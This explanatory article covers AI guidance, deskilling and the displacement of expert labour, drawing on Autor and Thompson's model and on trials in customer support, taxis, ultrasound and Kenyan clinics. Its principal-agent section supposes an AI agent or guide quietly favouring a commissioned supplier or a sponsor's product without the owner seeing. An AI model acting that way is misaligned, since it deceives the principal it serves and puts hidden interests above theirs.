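# AI assistance and human expertise: deskilling, displacement and the question of who acts for whom

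## What deskilling, displacement and acting on someone's behalf mean

Deskilling refers to several ways in which technology can reduce human skill or the value of that skill. The worry is older than computers, but artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it because AI can help with skilled work in two ways. It can guide an untrained person through the work step by step, or it can do the work on that person's behalf. Both make the customer less dependent on a trained specialist, but the two have different consequences for the specialist, for the beginner who hoped to become one, and for whoever has to notice when the AI is wrong.

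### Why expertise earns a premium

Expertise is the ability to do a specialised task that most people cannot do without training. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) writes that expertise pays only if it is necessary for reaching some objective and relatively scarce. He compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both save lives by making quick decisions that keep vehicles and people from colliding, but a controller needs years of education and apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could fill in for a crossing guard at short notice, but hardly any guards could do a controller's job. According to Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, the median controller earns $137,380 a year and the median crossing guard $36,370.

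Scarcity does not pay on its own either. Few people today can set type by hand, and few customers want them to.

The training that makes a skill scarce also keeps other people out of the job, so Autor and Thompson describe expertise as both a source of higher pay and a barrier to entry. Lowering the barrier helps people outside the occupation and tends to hurt those already in it. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson compared 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, and estimated the expertise in each task by how specialised the vocabulary of its description was. Occupations that required one standard deviation more expertise paid between 16% and 31% more, even after controlling for education and broad type of occupation.

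### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and being paid less for it

Skill loss means that a trained person becomes worse at doing a task unaided. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software with sophisticated automatic functions. When a less automated package replaced it, the accountants could no longer carry out one of their own accounting processes. Until then, workers and managers may not have noticed the loss. Losing a skill does harm when the worker is still responsible for the task, but not when nobody will need the skill again, as in the researchers' example of manual gear-shifting in a world of automatic cars.

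Failure to form skill occurs when a beginner who works with AI never acquires the skill that earlier beginners acquired. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes trainee doctors whose AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, so they get no practice in drawing one up. This is a warning based on how practice works, not a measurement of trainees. Measuring failure to form skill would also require a different study design from measuring skill loss. The accountants could compare themselves with what they used to manage, but trainees have no earlier ability to use as a baseline, so they have to be compared with people who learned without AI.

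Expertise is devalued when the market pays less for an intact skill because others can now produce similar results. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, cites London taxi drivers, whose hard-won knowledge of the streets lost its economic value once the navigation app Waze could direct anyone. The Oxford Martin School (2017) reported that salaried taxi drivers' incomes fell by 10% after the ride-hailing company Uber arrived, and attributed this to competition. The effect of navigation apps on drivers' pay is hard to separate from the effect of competition, since many of the new competitors could do without street knowledge only because an app supplied it.

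Displacement means that work once done by people is no longer offered to them, whether employers dismiss workers or never hire them. US accounting clerks are a plausible case. Software took over much of their basic bookkeeping, and Autor and Thompson estimate that their number fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. The average real pay of those who remained rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the harder parts of the job, such as tracking and pricing, and left the counting and shelving. These clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number rose by 175%. Displacement and devaluation can therefore occur separately. Autor and Thompson think the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people qualified for the harder job that remained, but concede that employers may simply have needed fewer clerks.

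Much of the literature conflates deskilling with displacement. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, count it as deskilling when an AI helps novices more than experts. In one experiment they review, 50 people who were not programmers tried to reproduce a web page with the help of a language model, and 95% finished in about the same time as professional programmers. Nobody in that experiment became worse at anything, but the result threatens programmers' pay. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues chose the term "skill erosion" because some writers also use "deskilling" for a management strategy of shifting work to cheaper, less skilled people, which the labour theorist Harry Braverman described in 1974.

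Medical writers have distinguished more carefully between losing a skill and never gaining it. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) use "deskilling" only for the loss of an acquired competence and call a trainee's failure to gain one "upskilling inhibition". In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this failure "never-skilling" and add "mis-skilling" for a flawed competence that is mistaken for genuine learning, as when a student absorbs an AI's mistakes.

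These outcomes require different measures. Devaluation appears in pay, and displacement in the number of jobs and vacancies. Skill loss and failure to form skill appear only in unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task after the AI is taken away. Good results with the AI don't show whether the person has kept or formed the skill. Greengrass (2026) explains in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that the effort that makes a task hard to learn is often what makes the learning last, so an aid that removes this effort can improve performance now but weaken it later.

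### One repair, divided four ways

An AI tool informs or advises a person, who decides and acts. AI guidance is advice that a tool gives during the work, while a person carries out each step. An AI agent takes actions itself towards a goal that someone has given it, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Autonomy is how far an AI can carry work through without a person deciding or acting.

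Suppose a washing machine in a laundromat stops draining. Fixing it takes several kinds of work. Autor and Thompson observe the same of plumbers, who diagnose problems, estimate costs, order supplies and schedule appointments as well as mending pipes. An AI can be used for any of these tasks.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who acts | Who answers for mistakes | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic consults an AI tool | The mechanic | The mechanic | The mechanic, as with any repair | The owner, for whom the mechanic works |
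| An AI guides an untrained attendant | The attendant in form, the AI in most of the substance | The attendant | The owner in the first instance; perhaps also the AI's provider | The owner, for whom the attendant works |
| An AI agent orders parts and books a mechanic | The AI, within limits the owner sets | The AI for the purchase and booking, the mechanic for the repair | The owner for the order, the mechanic for the repair | The owner |
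| An AI plans the job and hires a person to do it | The AI, within the owner's goal | The hired person | Unsettled among the owner, the AI's provider and the hired person | The owner |

A mechanic who asks the tool which faults fit the symptoms might get back a blocked filter, a dead pump and a bad sensor. She tests for each and may reject all three, because she can check the answer against her own knowledge. An attendant told to cut the power, shut off the water and open the rear panel can refuse any step, but without such knowledge he has no grounds for refusing one rather than another. That is why the table gives him the decision in form only. This also shows why one person's loss of skill matters to others. A mechanic who has relied on the tool for so long that she can no longer judge its answers is in the attendant's position, though her licence and liability are unchanged.

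When an agent buys the pump and books the appointment, the mechanic still does the skilled part of the repair, but a mistake has consequences before anyone reviews it. The owner can ignore bad advice, but he has to send back a wrong pump. How much this matters depends on the limits he sets, since an agent that needs his approval for each payment has far less autonomy than one with a budget and a deadline. Whether the software is legally his agent, as an employee or a broker can be, is a separate question.

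AI agents already hire people. RentAHuman, a marketplace founded in 2026, lets them engage people for physical tasks. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* describes the software taking the client's place by searching for workers, booking them and paying them from a digital wallet. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator lists an AI-managed laundromat among its experiments. The platform counts more than 776,000 sign-ups, a figure that JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) repeats, but this doesn't show how many people have found work. JURIST also notes that the agents doing the hiring usually work for a company or a developer. That company or developer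 is the principal, even though the AI looks like the client to the worker.

The attendant and the hired person may follow identical instructions, but they differ in who started the work. The attendant had a job to do and asked for help, whereas the AI picked the hired person and set the task. Research on earlier technology suggests that this difference matters to workers. Crowston and Bolici cite a 2022 study by Holm and Lorenz, which found that where computers gave orders, workers had less control over their pace and less freedom in their jobs, especially in medium-skilled work.

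The arrangements also don't line up neatly from less AI to more. The AI that talks the attendant through the repair determines nearly every detail of it without touching anything. The agent that orders the pump spends real money but may leave every technical judgement to the mechanic.

### The principal-agent problem

When one party acts for another, the two may want different things. The owner of the laundromat wants a cheap repair that lasts, while the mechanic may earn more by fitting a new pump than by clearing a blocked one. This difference is harmful mainly because the owner cannot see everything relevant. Only the mechanic knows whether the pump is dead, which economists call hidden information. The owner also doesn't watch her work, so he cannot tell a careful job from a hasty one, which is called hidden action. The principal-agent problem is the combination of different interests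 with either hidden information or hidden action. As a result, the owner may pay for a pump he doesn't need.

A second quote gives the owner some of the information he lacks, and a warranty makes the mechanic bear part of the cost of careless work. These remedies help, but no remedy removes the problem, because the owner hires the mechanic for knowledge he doesn't have, and without that knowledge he has trouble checking her work.

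AI guidance might narrow this gap, since an owner can ask an AI whether the pump is really the likely cause of the symptoms. An AI agent creates a new gap of the same kind. The agent isn't paid, but its provider might take a commission from a parts supplier, or the agent might choose the cheapest part when the owner cared more about durability. The owner sees the order confirmation but might not see which suppliers the agent passed over. An AI guide could also give slanted advice, such as steering the attendant towards a sponsor's pump, though the attendant would see each step before taking it and might be able to judge whether it was right.

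When the AI hires someone, there are two such relationships in a row. The owner has to rely on the AI, and the AI has to rely on a person it cannot watch. Built In mentions that some RentAHuman jobs consist of checking real-world conditions for an AI, so an AI could in principle hire one person to inspect another's work.

### Where opinion divides

Four views dominate the argument over these arrangements. Autor holds that guidance can spread expertise by letting workers with some foundational training take on decisions that doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals now keep to themselves. Others expect the same guidance to make expertise less valuable, because a skill that anyone can borrow is no longer scarce. Autor himself, in his lecture slides, lists making expertise too abundant as one way an innovation can hurt labour. Those who want AI to act for people point to the work that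 people would gladly hand over, such as comparing suppliers and chasing appointments, and would still have to do themselves if AI only gave advice. Those who want AI only to advise answer that a person who makes and carries out a decision can still stop mistakes and remains clearly responsible for them. The first two views are predictions about pay and access, and the other two are recommendations about design, so someone who expects guidance to spread expertise could still take either side on whether AI should act for people.

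## The case that AI guidance opens expert work to more people

Autor bases his hope that guidance can spread expertise on his reading of economic history. In his 2024 essay, Autor writes that factories ruined many artisans but later needed large numbers of machinists, typists and bookkeepers, who earned decent pay for following rules accurately. Computers took over much of this work because they follow rules faster and more cheaply than people. They could not replace professionals whose decisions can't be reduced to rules, such as how to treat a particular cancer patient. These professionals became more valuable because computers let them spend less time finding information and more time acting on it. Many people who would once have become clerks took badly paid work such as cleaning, catering or security.

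AI learns from examples, without a programmer writing out every rule, so it can pick up some of the judgement that experts gain through practice and struggle to explain. Autor infers that it could reverse what computers did by letting people with less training share in expert decisions, which would improve their jobs and make the services cheaper. He cites an estimate that over four decades, US prices rose relative to household incomes by about 200% for health care and 600% for education. He attributes part of the rise to the cost of employing elite professionals.

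His main example of such a change is the nurse practitioner, an occupation that grew without AI. Nurse practitioners are US nurses with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which once only doctors could do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and the median nurse practitioner earned $125,900 in 2022. So a wider group can share expert decisions and still earn well. Electronic records helped, but the occupation exists mainly because its founders set up training programmes, created a certificate and won changes in the law against the opposition of the doctors' lobby. This suggests that AI guidance, however good, won't open much work where the law still reserves the decision for a licensed profession.

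### The training that guidance requires

Autor imagines replacing the fuse box in his 19th-century house with the help of a YouTube video. He has never touched an electrician's pliers, and when his fuse box differs from the one in the video, he risks a shock or a fire. Someone who already knew how to handle high-voltage circuits could use the same video safely. Autor expects much the same of AI guidance. It might let an experienced medical worker insert an unfamiliar type of catheter, but he doesn't expect it to let untrained people do such work in general, because someone has to cope when the procedure departs from the instructions. By his argument, AI guidance would help a mechanic repair an unfamiliar washing machine much more than it would help the laundromat attendant.

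Even thorough training may not be enough to use AI well. Autor describes an experiment in which Nikhil Agarwal of MIT and his co-authors gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of them. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve, because they often overrode the AI's confident predictions and often followed its uncertain ones when their own judgement was better. Autor concludes that professionals will have to learn how to use AI well.

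He calls his thesis a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast, and he also describes the opposite outcome. He worries that AI could devalue expertise, rather than that it will cause mass unemployment. If AI let anyone do expert work, employers could replace any worker with any other, and most wealth would go to the owners of AI. The outcome he hopes for depends on his condition that guidance works only for people with some foundational training. While that holds, the training can still earn a premium, but a guide so good that nobody needed any training would bring about the outcome he fears.

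If expertise becomes cheaper, people may buy more of it, so the number of experts need not fall. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless. He concedes that other kinds of work will shrink, as farming did when its share of US employment fell from about 35% in 1900 to about 1% in 2022.

### Why the weakest performers gain most

A novice often fails because she doesn't know what to do next in a particular case. AI guidance can supply that judgement when she needs it, but an expert already has it. If guidance works this way, the weakest performers should gain the most and the best should gain little.

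The best-known evidence, now several years old, comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from US small businesses by chat. During the chats, an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, linked to technical documents and suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers, so beginners were in effect getting tips from the firm's best staff.

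The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people could train the staff, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers could therefore compare changes in workers' output after they got the assistant with changes among colleagues who didn't have it yet. On average, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small decline in quality. Beginners who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

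The kinds of problem the assistant helped with most also fit the mechanism. It shortened chats by about 14% on moderately rare topics, compared with about 10% on the most common and 11% on the rarest. Presumably, workers already knew how to handle the common problems, and the software had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

Sometimes the assistant failed for a few minutes or hours, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how workers performed without it. During these outages, workers who had been using the assistant finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The gain was small after one month of use but clear after three, and only workers who had followed the suggestions closely kept it. This suggests that they had learned from the software and weren't merely copying it. But outages were rare, the chats during them may have been unusual, and the researchers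 could see only how long each chat lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem.

Newer assistants also appear to be popular with low-performing workers. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, 77% of 191 low performers agreed that the AI's suggestions made them faster, and 64% agreed that the suggestions were good. These figures reflect the workers' opinions rather than measurements of their output.

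The pattern also appears in taxi driving, which has little in common with customer support. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, who could use an app called AI Navi for free in December 2019. The app predicted where passengers would be and suggested a route to find them. Drivers tended to switch it on when business was slow, so a simple comparison would have made the app look harmful. Searches lasted 15.6 minutes on average with it on and 11.7 minutes with it off. The researchers therefore compared each driver's searches with the app on to the same driver's searches with it off, and adjusted for the district, date and hour.

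On that basis, the app shortened searches by 5% overall. Search time fell by about 7% for the least skilled third of drivers and hardly at all for the most skilled third, which narrowed the gap between them by 14%. Skill here meant how quickly a driver had found passengers in the previous two months. Drivers used the app for only 5% of searches, and 61% of drivers never tried it, so the estimate rests on few app-assisted searches. Kanazawa and colleagues point out that a driver who finds a passenger sooner may have taken that passenger from another driver. If every driver used the app, the gains might disappear unless shorter waits attracted more customers.

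The Yokohama result is a milder version of what happened to London's taxi drivers. An app that helps weaker drivers find passengers also makes stronger drivers' skill at this less distinctive. In a University of Tokyo press release, Kawaguchi suggests that employers may come to hire drivers for other qualities, such as communication skills.

Both studies found weaker workers catching up, but because everyone studied already had the job, the studies could not show that guidance lets people into work that had been closed to them. Medicine offers better tests of that.

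### Nurses taking heart scans

To take a usable ultrasound image of the heart, the operator has to hold the probe at precise angles and adjust for each patient's ribs, breathing and build. Trained sonographers normally do this, and cardiologists interpret the images. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Caption Guidance, the first software to coach operators through a heart scan in real time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes the trial behind the decision, in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. Experts found 98.8% of the scans good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

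In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial of newer software, HeartFocus, in Bordeaux and New York between November 2023 and August 2024. Eight nurses new to ultrasound had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients each. They then scanned 30 patients each while the software showed them how to move the probe and recorded automatically once the image was good enough. An expert also scanned each patient without the software. Five cardiologists who didn't know who had taken which scan judged all the nurses' scans adequate for the four main assessments: the size of the left ventricle, its function, the size of the right ventricle and fluid around the heart.

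The nurses did less well on a harder view, that of the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. Their images were good enough to judge the vein's size in 78% of patients, compared with 98% for the experts. The trial had no group of nurses working without the software, so it can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the training. Some of the researchers work for DESKi, which makes HeartFocus.

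In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment With Sonography in Trauma* (2023), 30 novices took ultrasound scans that doctors use to look for internal injuries. Those with AI guidance produced acceptable images 84% of the time, compared with 68% for those without it. The guidance helped, but most of the unguided scans were acceptable too.

Two small tests from 2026 found no such benefit for beginners. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* found that AI help improved heart images only when the operator already had experience. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* found no immediate benefit for 14 novices scanning the abdomen. They had only 20 minutes of instruction, and their software named the organs and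 graded the image. The nurses in the HeartFocus trial had far more preparation, and their software showed them where to move the probe. Someone who can't yet steer a probe may gain little from learning that the picture is poor. If so, guidance most helps people who know just enough to act on it, rather than complete beginners, which is close to Autor's condition.

The nurses also took over only part of the expert's job. They produced the images, but cardiologists still had to read them, and even an adequate image is of little use to a patient until someone interprets it. According to *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, another 2026 review, in most studies of guided scanning, experts judge whether the images are adequate.

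### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

In Kenyan primary care, the AI advises on the medical decision itself. Clinical officers deliver much of this care, often with no senior colleague to consult. They study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, so they have the kind of foundation Autor has in mind. Penda Health, a chain of clinics based in Nairobi, built them a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever an officer completes part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model checks it, but the officer still decides what to do. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red warning stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

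*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at Penda, a primary care provider that gave an AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors who did not know which group a visit came from rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

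In the tool's first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. The share in which clinicians with the tool triggered any red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, while the rate in the other group hardly changed. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning, though they may partly have been learning what the software flags.

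A later randomised trial at the same chain could not confirm that fewer errors in the records meant healthier patients. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Reviewers of the records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, which cost about four US cents per patient to run.

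The result may have been weak because officers often set good advice aside. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This time the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better than GPT-4o, but a better model will do little for patients if officers treat its advice the same way.

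### Whether borrowed performance is enough

The main objection to this evidence is that people can do well with help without having the skill themselves. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, considers the outage evidence only suggestive, and learning experiments with students have given less encouraging results. Lacking the skill matters when the tool is unavailable or its advice is wrong. In a test Tsipursky describes, researchers gave management consultants a problem chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants with the AI were 19% less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

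Defenders of AI guidance reply that patients and customers need the result, whether or not the worker could have reached it alone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

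This reply is strongest where the alternative to a guided worker is no expert. According to Agweyu and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The reply is weaker in a New York hospital, where the patient could have had the experienced sonographer instead.

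The reply also has to meet its own standard of better results, and there is less evidence that AI guidance improves results than that it improves performance. The support workers' customers got quicker answers, but their satisfaction did not change on average. Njeri's patient seems to have benefited, but the trial of the same tool found no clear effect across thousands of other patients.

Even where the reply is right, it is awkward for Autor, because if customers need only the result, they have little reason to pay extra for someone who could have produced it without help.

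## The case that AI guidance makes expertise cheap

Employers, like customers, have little reason to pay for skill they can do without. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman (1974) argued that employers also organise work so that they need less skill. He started from a point made by the 19th-century mathematician Charles Babbage. If one craftsman makes a whole pin, the owner pays a craftsman's wage even for the simplest steps. By dividing the work, the owner can pay for expensive skill only in the steps that need it and hire cheap labour for the rest.

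The American engineer Frederick Taylor, who developed "scientific management" from the 1880s, wanted managers to decide exactly how to do each job and workers to follow their instructions. He wrote that the system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines. At the Midvale Steel Works, where the machinists were deliberately holding back output, he had earlier taught unskilled labourers to run the lathes. Once they knew the trade, they sided with the machinists, and Taylor needed about three years to break the resistance. With an AI guide, an employer wouldn't have to teach workers the trade.

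Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine such a guide for aircraft maintenance. It watches through a camera on a hard hat and talks "any kid with a screwdriver" through inspections and repairs. In 2024 the US had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians. Their median pay was $79,000, and the job requires vocational training and federal certification. The economists argue that airlines would be foolish to keep paying that much if the work came to need only basic tools and a willingness to follow directions. They expect pay to fall even if airlines hired more people.

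Braverman thought that production was absorbing more and more science, but that managers and engineers held most of this knowledge while the mass of workers understood less of what they were doing. He did not claim that the average level of skill in society would fall. He blamed the pursuit of profit, rather than the machines, for the workers' loss of understanding. By his time a single machine turned coils of wire into pins ready for sale, and he saw no technical reason why its operators couldn't also help design and repair it.

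The main historical reply, which Autor makes in his account of the factories, is that new technology also creates skilled work. The earnings of Britain's weavers fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, but British wages eventually rose. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. This is a good answer to the claim that technology must cheapen all work permanently, but it would not have helped the weavers much. Autor and Thompson note that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising, and that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills became obsolete. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work in the US appeared in factories and offices, close to the jobs that machines were taking. Since then it has appeared mainly in professional, technical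 and managerial jobs, which often require a degree. AI may not create enough new work either. According to The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu warned at an event on the 2026 paper that AI was not heading in that direction.

### When software takes over the hardest task

History supports both sides because automation can make a job easier or harder to enter. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson try to explain when each happens.

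The argument starts from the fact that an occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers can't easily separate. Most professionals, for example, file their own travel receipts, since only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Each worker therefore has to be able to do every task that software hasn't taken over, and the hardest of these determines who can hold the job.

In the formal model, workers' expertise, *e*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An occupation's level, *φ*, is the difficulty of its hardest task. Machines can do all expert tasks up to a level *I*, which rises as technology improves. A worker can enter an occupation if *e* or *I* is at least *φ*.

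In an occupation with *φ* = 0.6, 40% of workers qualify. If *I* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the same 40% qualify, but software does more of their easier tasks, so they produce more and their pay rises. When *I* reaches 0.6, software takes over the last expert task, and anyone can do what remains. Pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work, and employment jumps. Better software can therefore keep raising experts' pay until it eliminates their premium, so rising pay doesn't prove that an expert's position is safe.

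In practice, software does not always take over the easier tasks first, so Autor and Thompson use a looser version of the idea when they analyze data. They expect pay to fall and employment to rise in an occupation that loses tasks harder than its average, and the reverse in one that loses easier tasks. This is only an approximation, because the hardest task determines who can enter an occupation in their model, while their data measure the average.

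AI guidance fits the model if deciding what to do counts as a separate task. The aircraft guide takes over the deciding and leaves the trainee the manual work, so Acemoglu and colleagues class it as automation. They contrast it with a hypothetical assistant that suggests tests and repairs to trained technicians but needs an experienced user. They expect this assistant to help all technicians with rare faults, but concede that it might also let novices compete for work once reserved for veterans. Even the kind of guidance that Autor hopes for could therefore make some expertise cheaper.

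### Measuring expertise by its vocabulary

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay or on their own opinion of each job. They reasoned that specialists develop their own words for things they discuss often, so a word that is rare in general use and appears mostly in one field suggests specialised knowledge. An example is "elasticity", which appears mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it is weaker evidence of the expertise a job requires because it appears in law, medicine and literature.

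A word-frequency guide for teachers, based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading, scores each word by how common it is and how widely it is spread across subjects. The scale is logarithmic, so "color", which scores 61.0, is almost a thousand times as common as "luminance", which scores 30.5. Autor and Thompson averaged the scores of the words in each task description, then averaged the task scores for each occupation. They reversed the scale so that rarer words meant more expertise.

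The method can misjudge expertise. "Mop" is rare in print but is not a specialist term, so the researchers adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Some difficult work is also described in common words, such as the "procedures for physical testing of materials" that physicists devise. The measure performs particularly badly for managers and executives, whose job descriptions are full of phrases such as "prepare plans". Within that group, occupations with higher measured expertise tended to pay less.

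Autor and Thompson then compared US government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Because the wording had changed, they matched tasks using a language model that represents sentences with similar meanings as nearby points. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as new. For file clerks, entering data with a keypunch machine was removed and entering data into computer systems was new. Someone else might call these the same task with new equipment, so the results depend partly on how close a match has to be.

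Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise in expertise of one standard deviation predicted 18% higher pay, and a rise of one-tenth of a standard deviation predicted about 5% fewer jobs. A 10% increase in the number of tasks predicted about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. A job that comes to need less expertise may therefore pay less but employ more people, while one that loses tasks tends to employ fewer.

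These relationships are statistically clear, but the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation in pay growth across occupations and 2.3% of the variation in job growth. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

Autor and Thompson also looked for signs of cause and effect. Computers are best at routine tasks, which made up 66% of the tasks that disappeared and 17% of the new ones. For each occupation, they calculated how its expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished. They based this on the 1977 descriptions, which later changes in pay could not have influenced. Relative pay fell in the occupations that stood to lose expertise and rose in those that stood to gain it.

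The result for employment was weaker. It was statistically significant only when four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators, were left out. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some simple work that only people can do, but when a telephone exchange connects calls by itself, there may be no such work left for newcomers.

### Two kinds of clerk, and the taxi drivers

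The model could explain why accounting clerks and inventory clerks had opposite fortunes, even though both did a great deal of routine work in 1980. The figures below come from Autor and Thompson, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that software took over | Basic bookkeeping, filing and arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
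| Work left for people | Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving | Counting and shelving |
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.538 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

In 1980 the inventory clerks earned more than the accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned almost $6 an hour less.

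Other explanations account for part of this. Online retailers needed many more warehouse workers, regardless of the software. But higher demand alone should have raised inventory clerks' pay. Their pay fell, which suggests that the number of people able to do the job grew even faster than demand. Accounting clerks' average pay rose, although a fall in demand alone should have lowered it. However, that average could have risen without anyone getting a raise if the least skilled clerks left. Autor and Thompson suspect that in general both the mix of workers and the pay for the job changed, but they can't confidently separate the two.

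In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson applies the same reasoning to taxi drivers and says that satellite navigation led to lower wages but many more drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the average worker's. They attribute both changes to ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft. These apps also let drivers work without a medallion, the permit that many American taxis needed, so the number of drivers may have risen partly because the legal barrier was lower.

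### Who gains and who pays

People who could not previously get the job are among those who benefit. A ride-hailing driver may earn less than taxi drivers used to, but more than in the job he would otherwise have had. Inventory clerks as a group appear to have earned more than twice as much per hour in 2018 as in 1980, based on their number multiplied by their average pay. By the same measure, accounting clerks' earnings fell slightly. Cheaper expertise can therefore raise workers' total pay while lowering their average pay.

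Customers gain if lower costs lead to lower prices or better access. Autor and Thompson expect that if AI could diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners might take on more of doctors' work and earn more, while doctors' pay might fall. Patients in rural areas that struggle to attract specialists might benefit most. Autor and Thompson also expect the medical profession to try to prevent these changes.

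The losers are mainly people who trained while the skill was scarce. A mechanic who spent years qualifying can't get them back when her replacement needs only an afternoon. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Word processors saved them time typing, whereas AI threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always increases total output but never makes everyone better off.

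The same tool can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. According to Autor and Thompson, AI that writes routine code removes some of a senior programmer's simplest work but much of a junior's most expert work. They expect pay to rise for seniors and fall for beginners as people with less technical skill enter the field. Hiring data can test this, but the forecast for seniors holds only as long as AI does not take over their design work.

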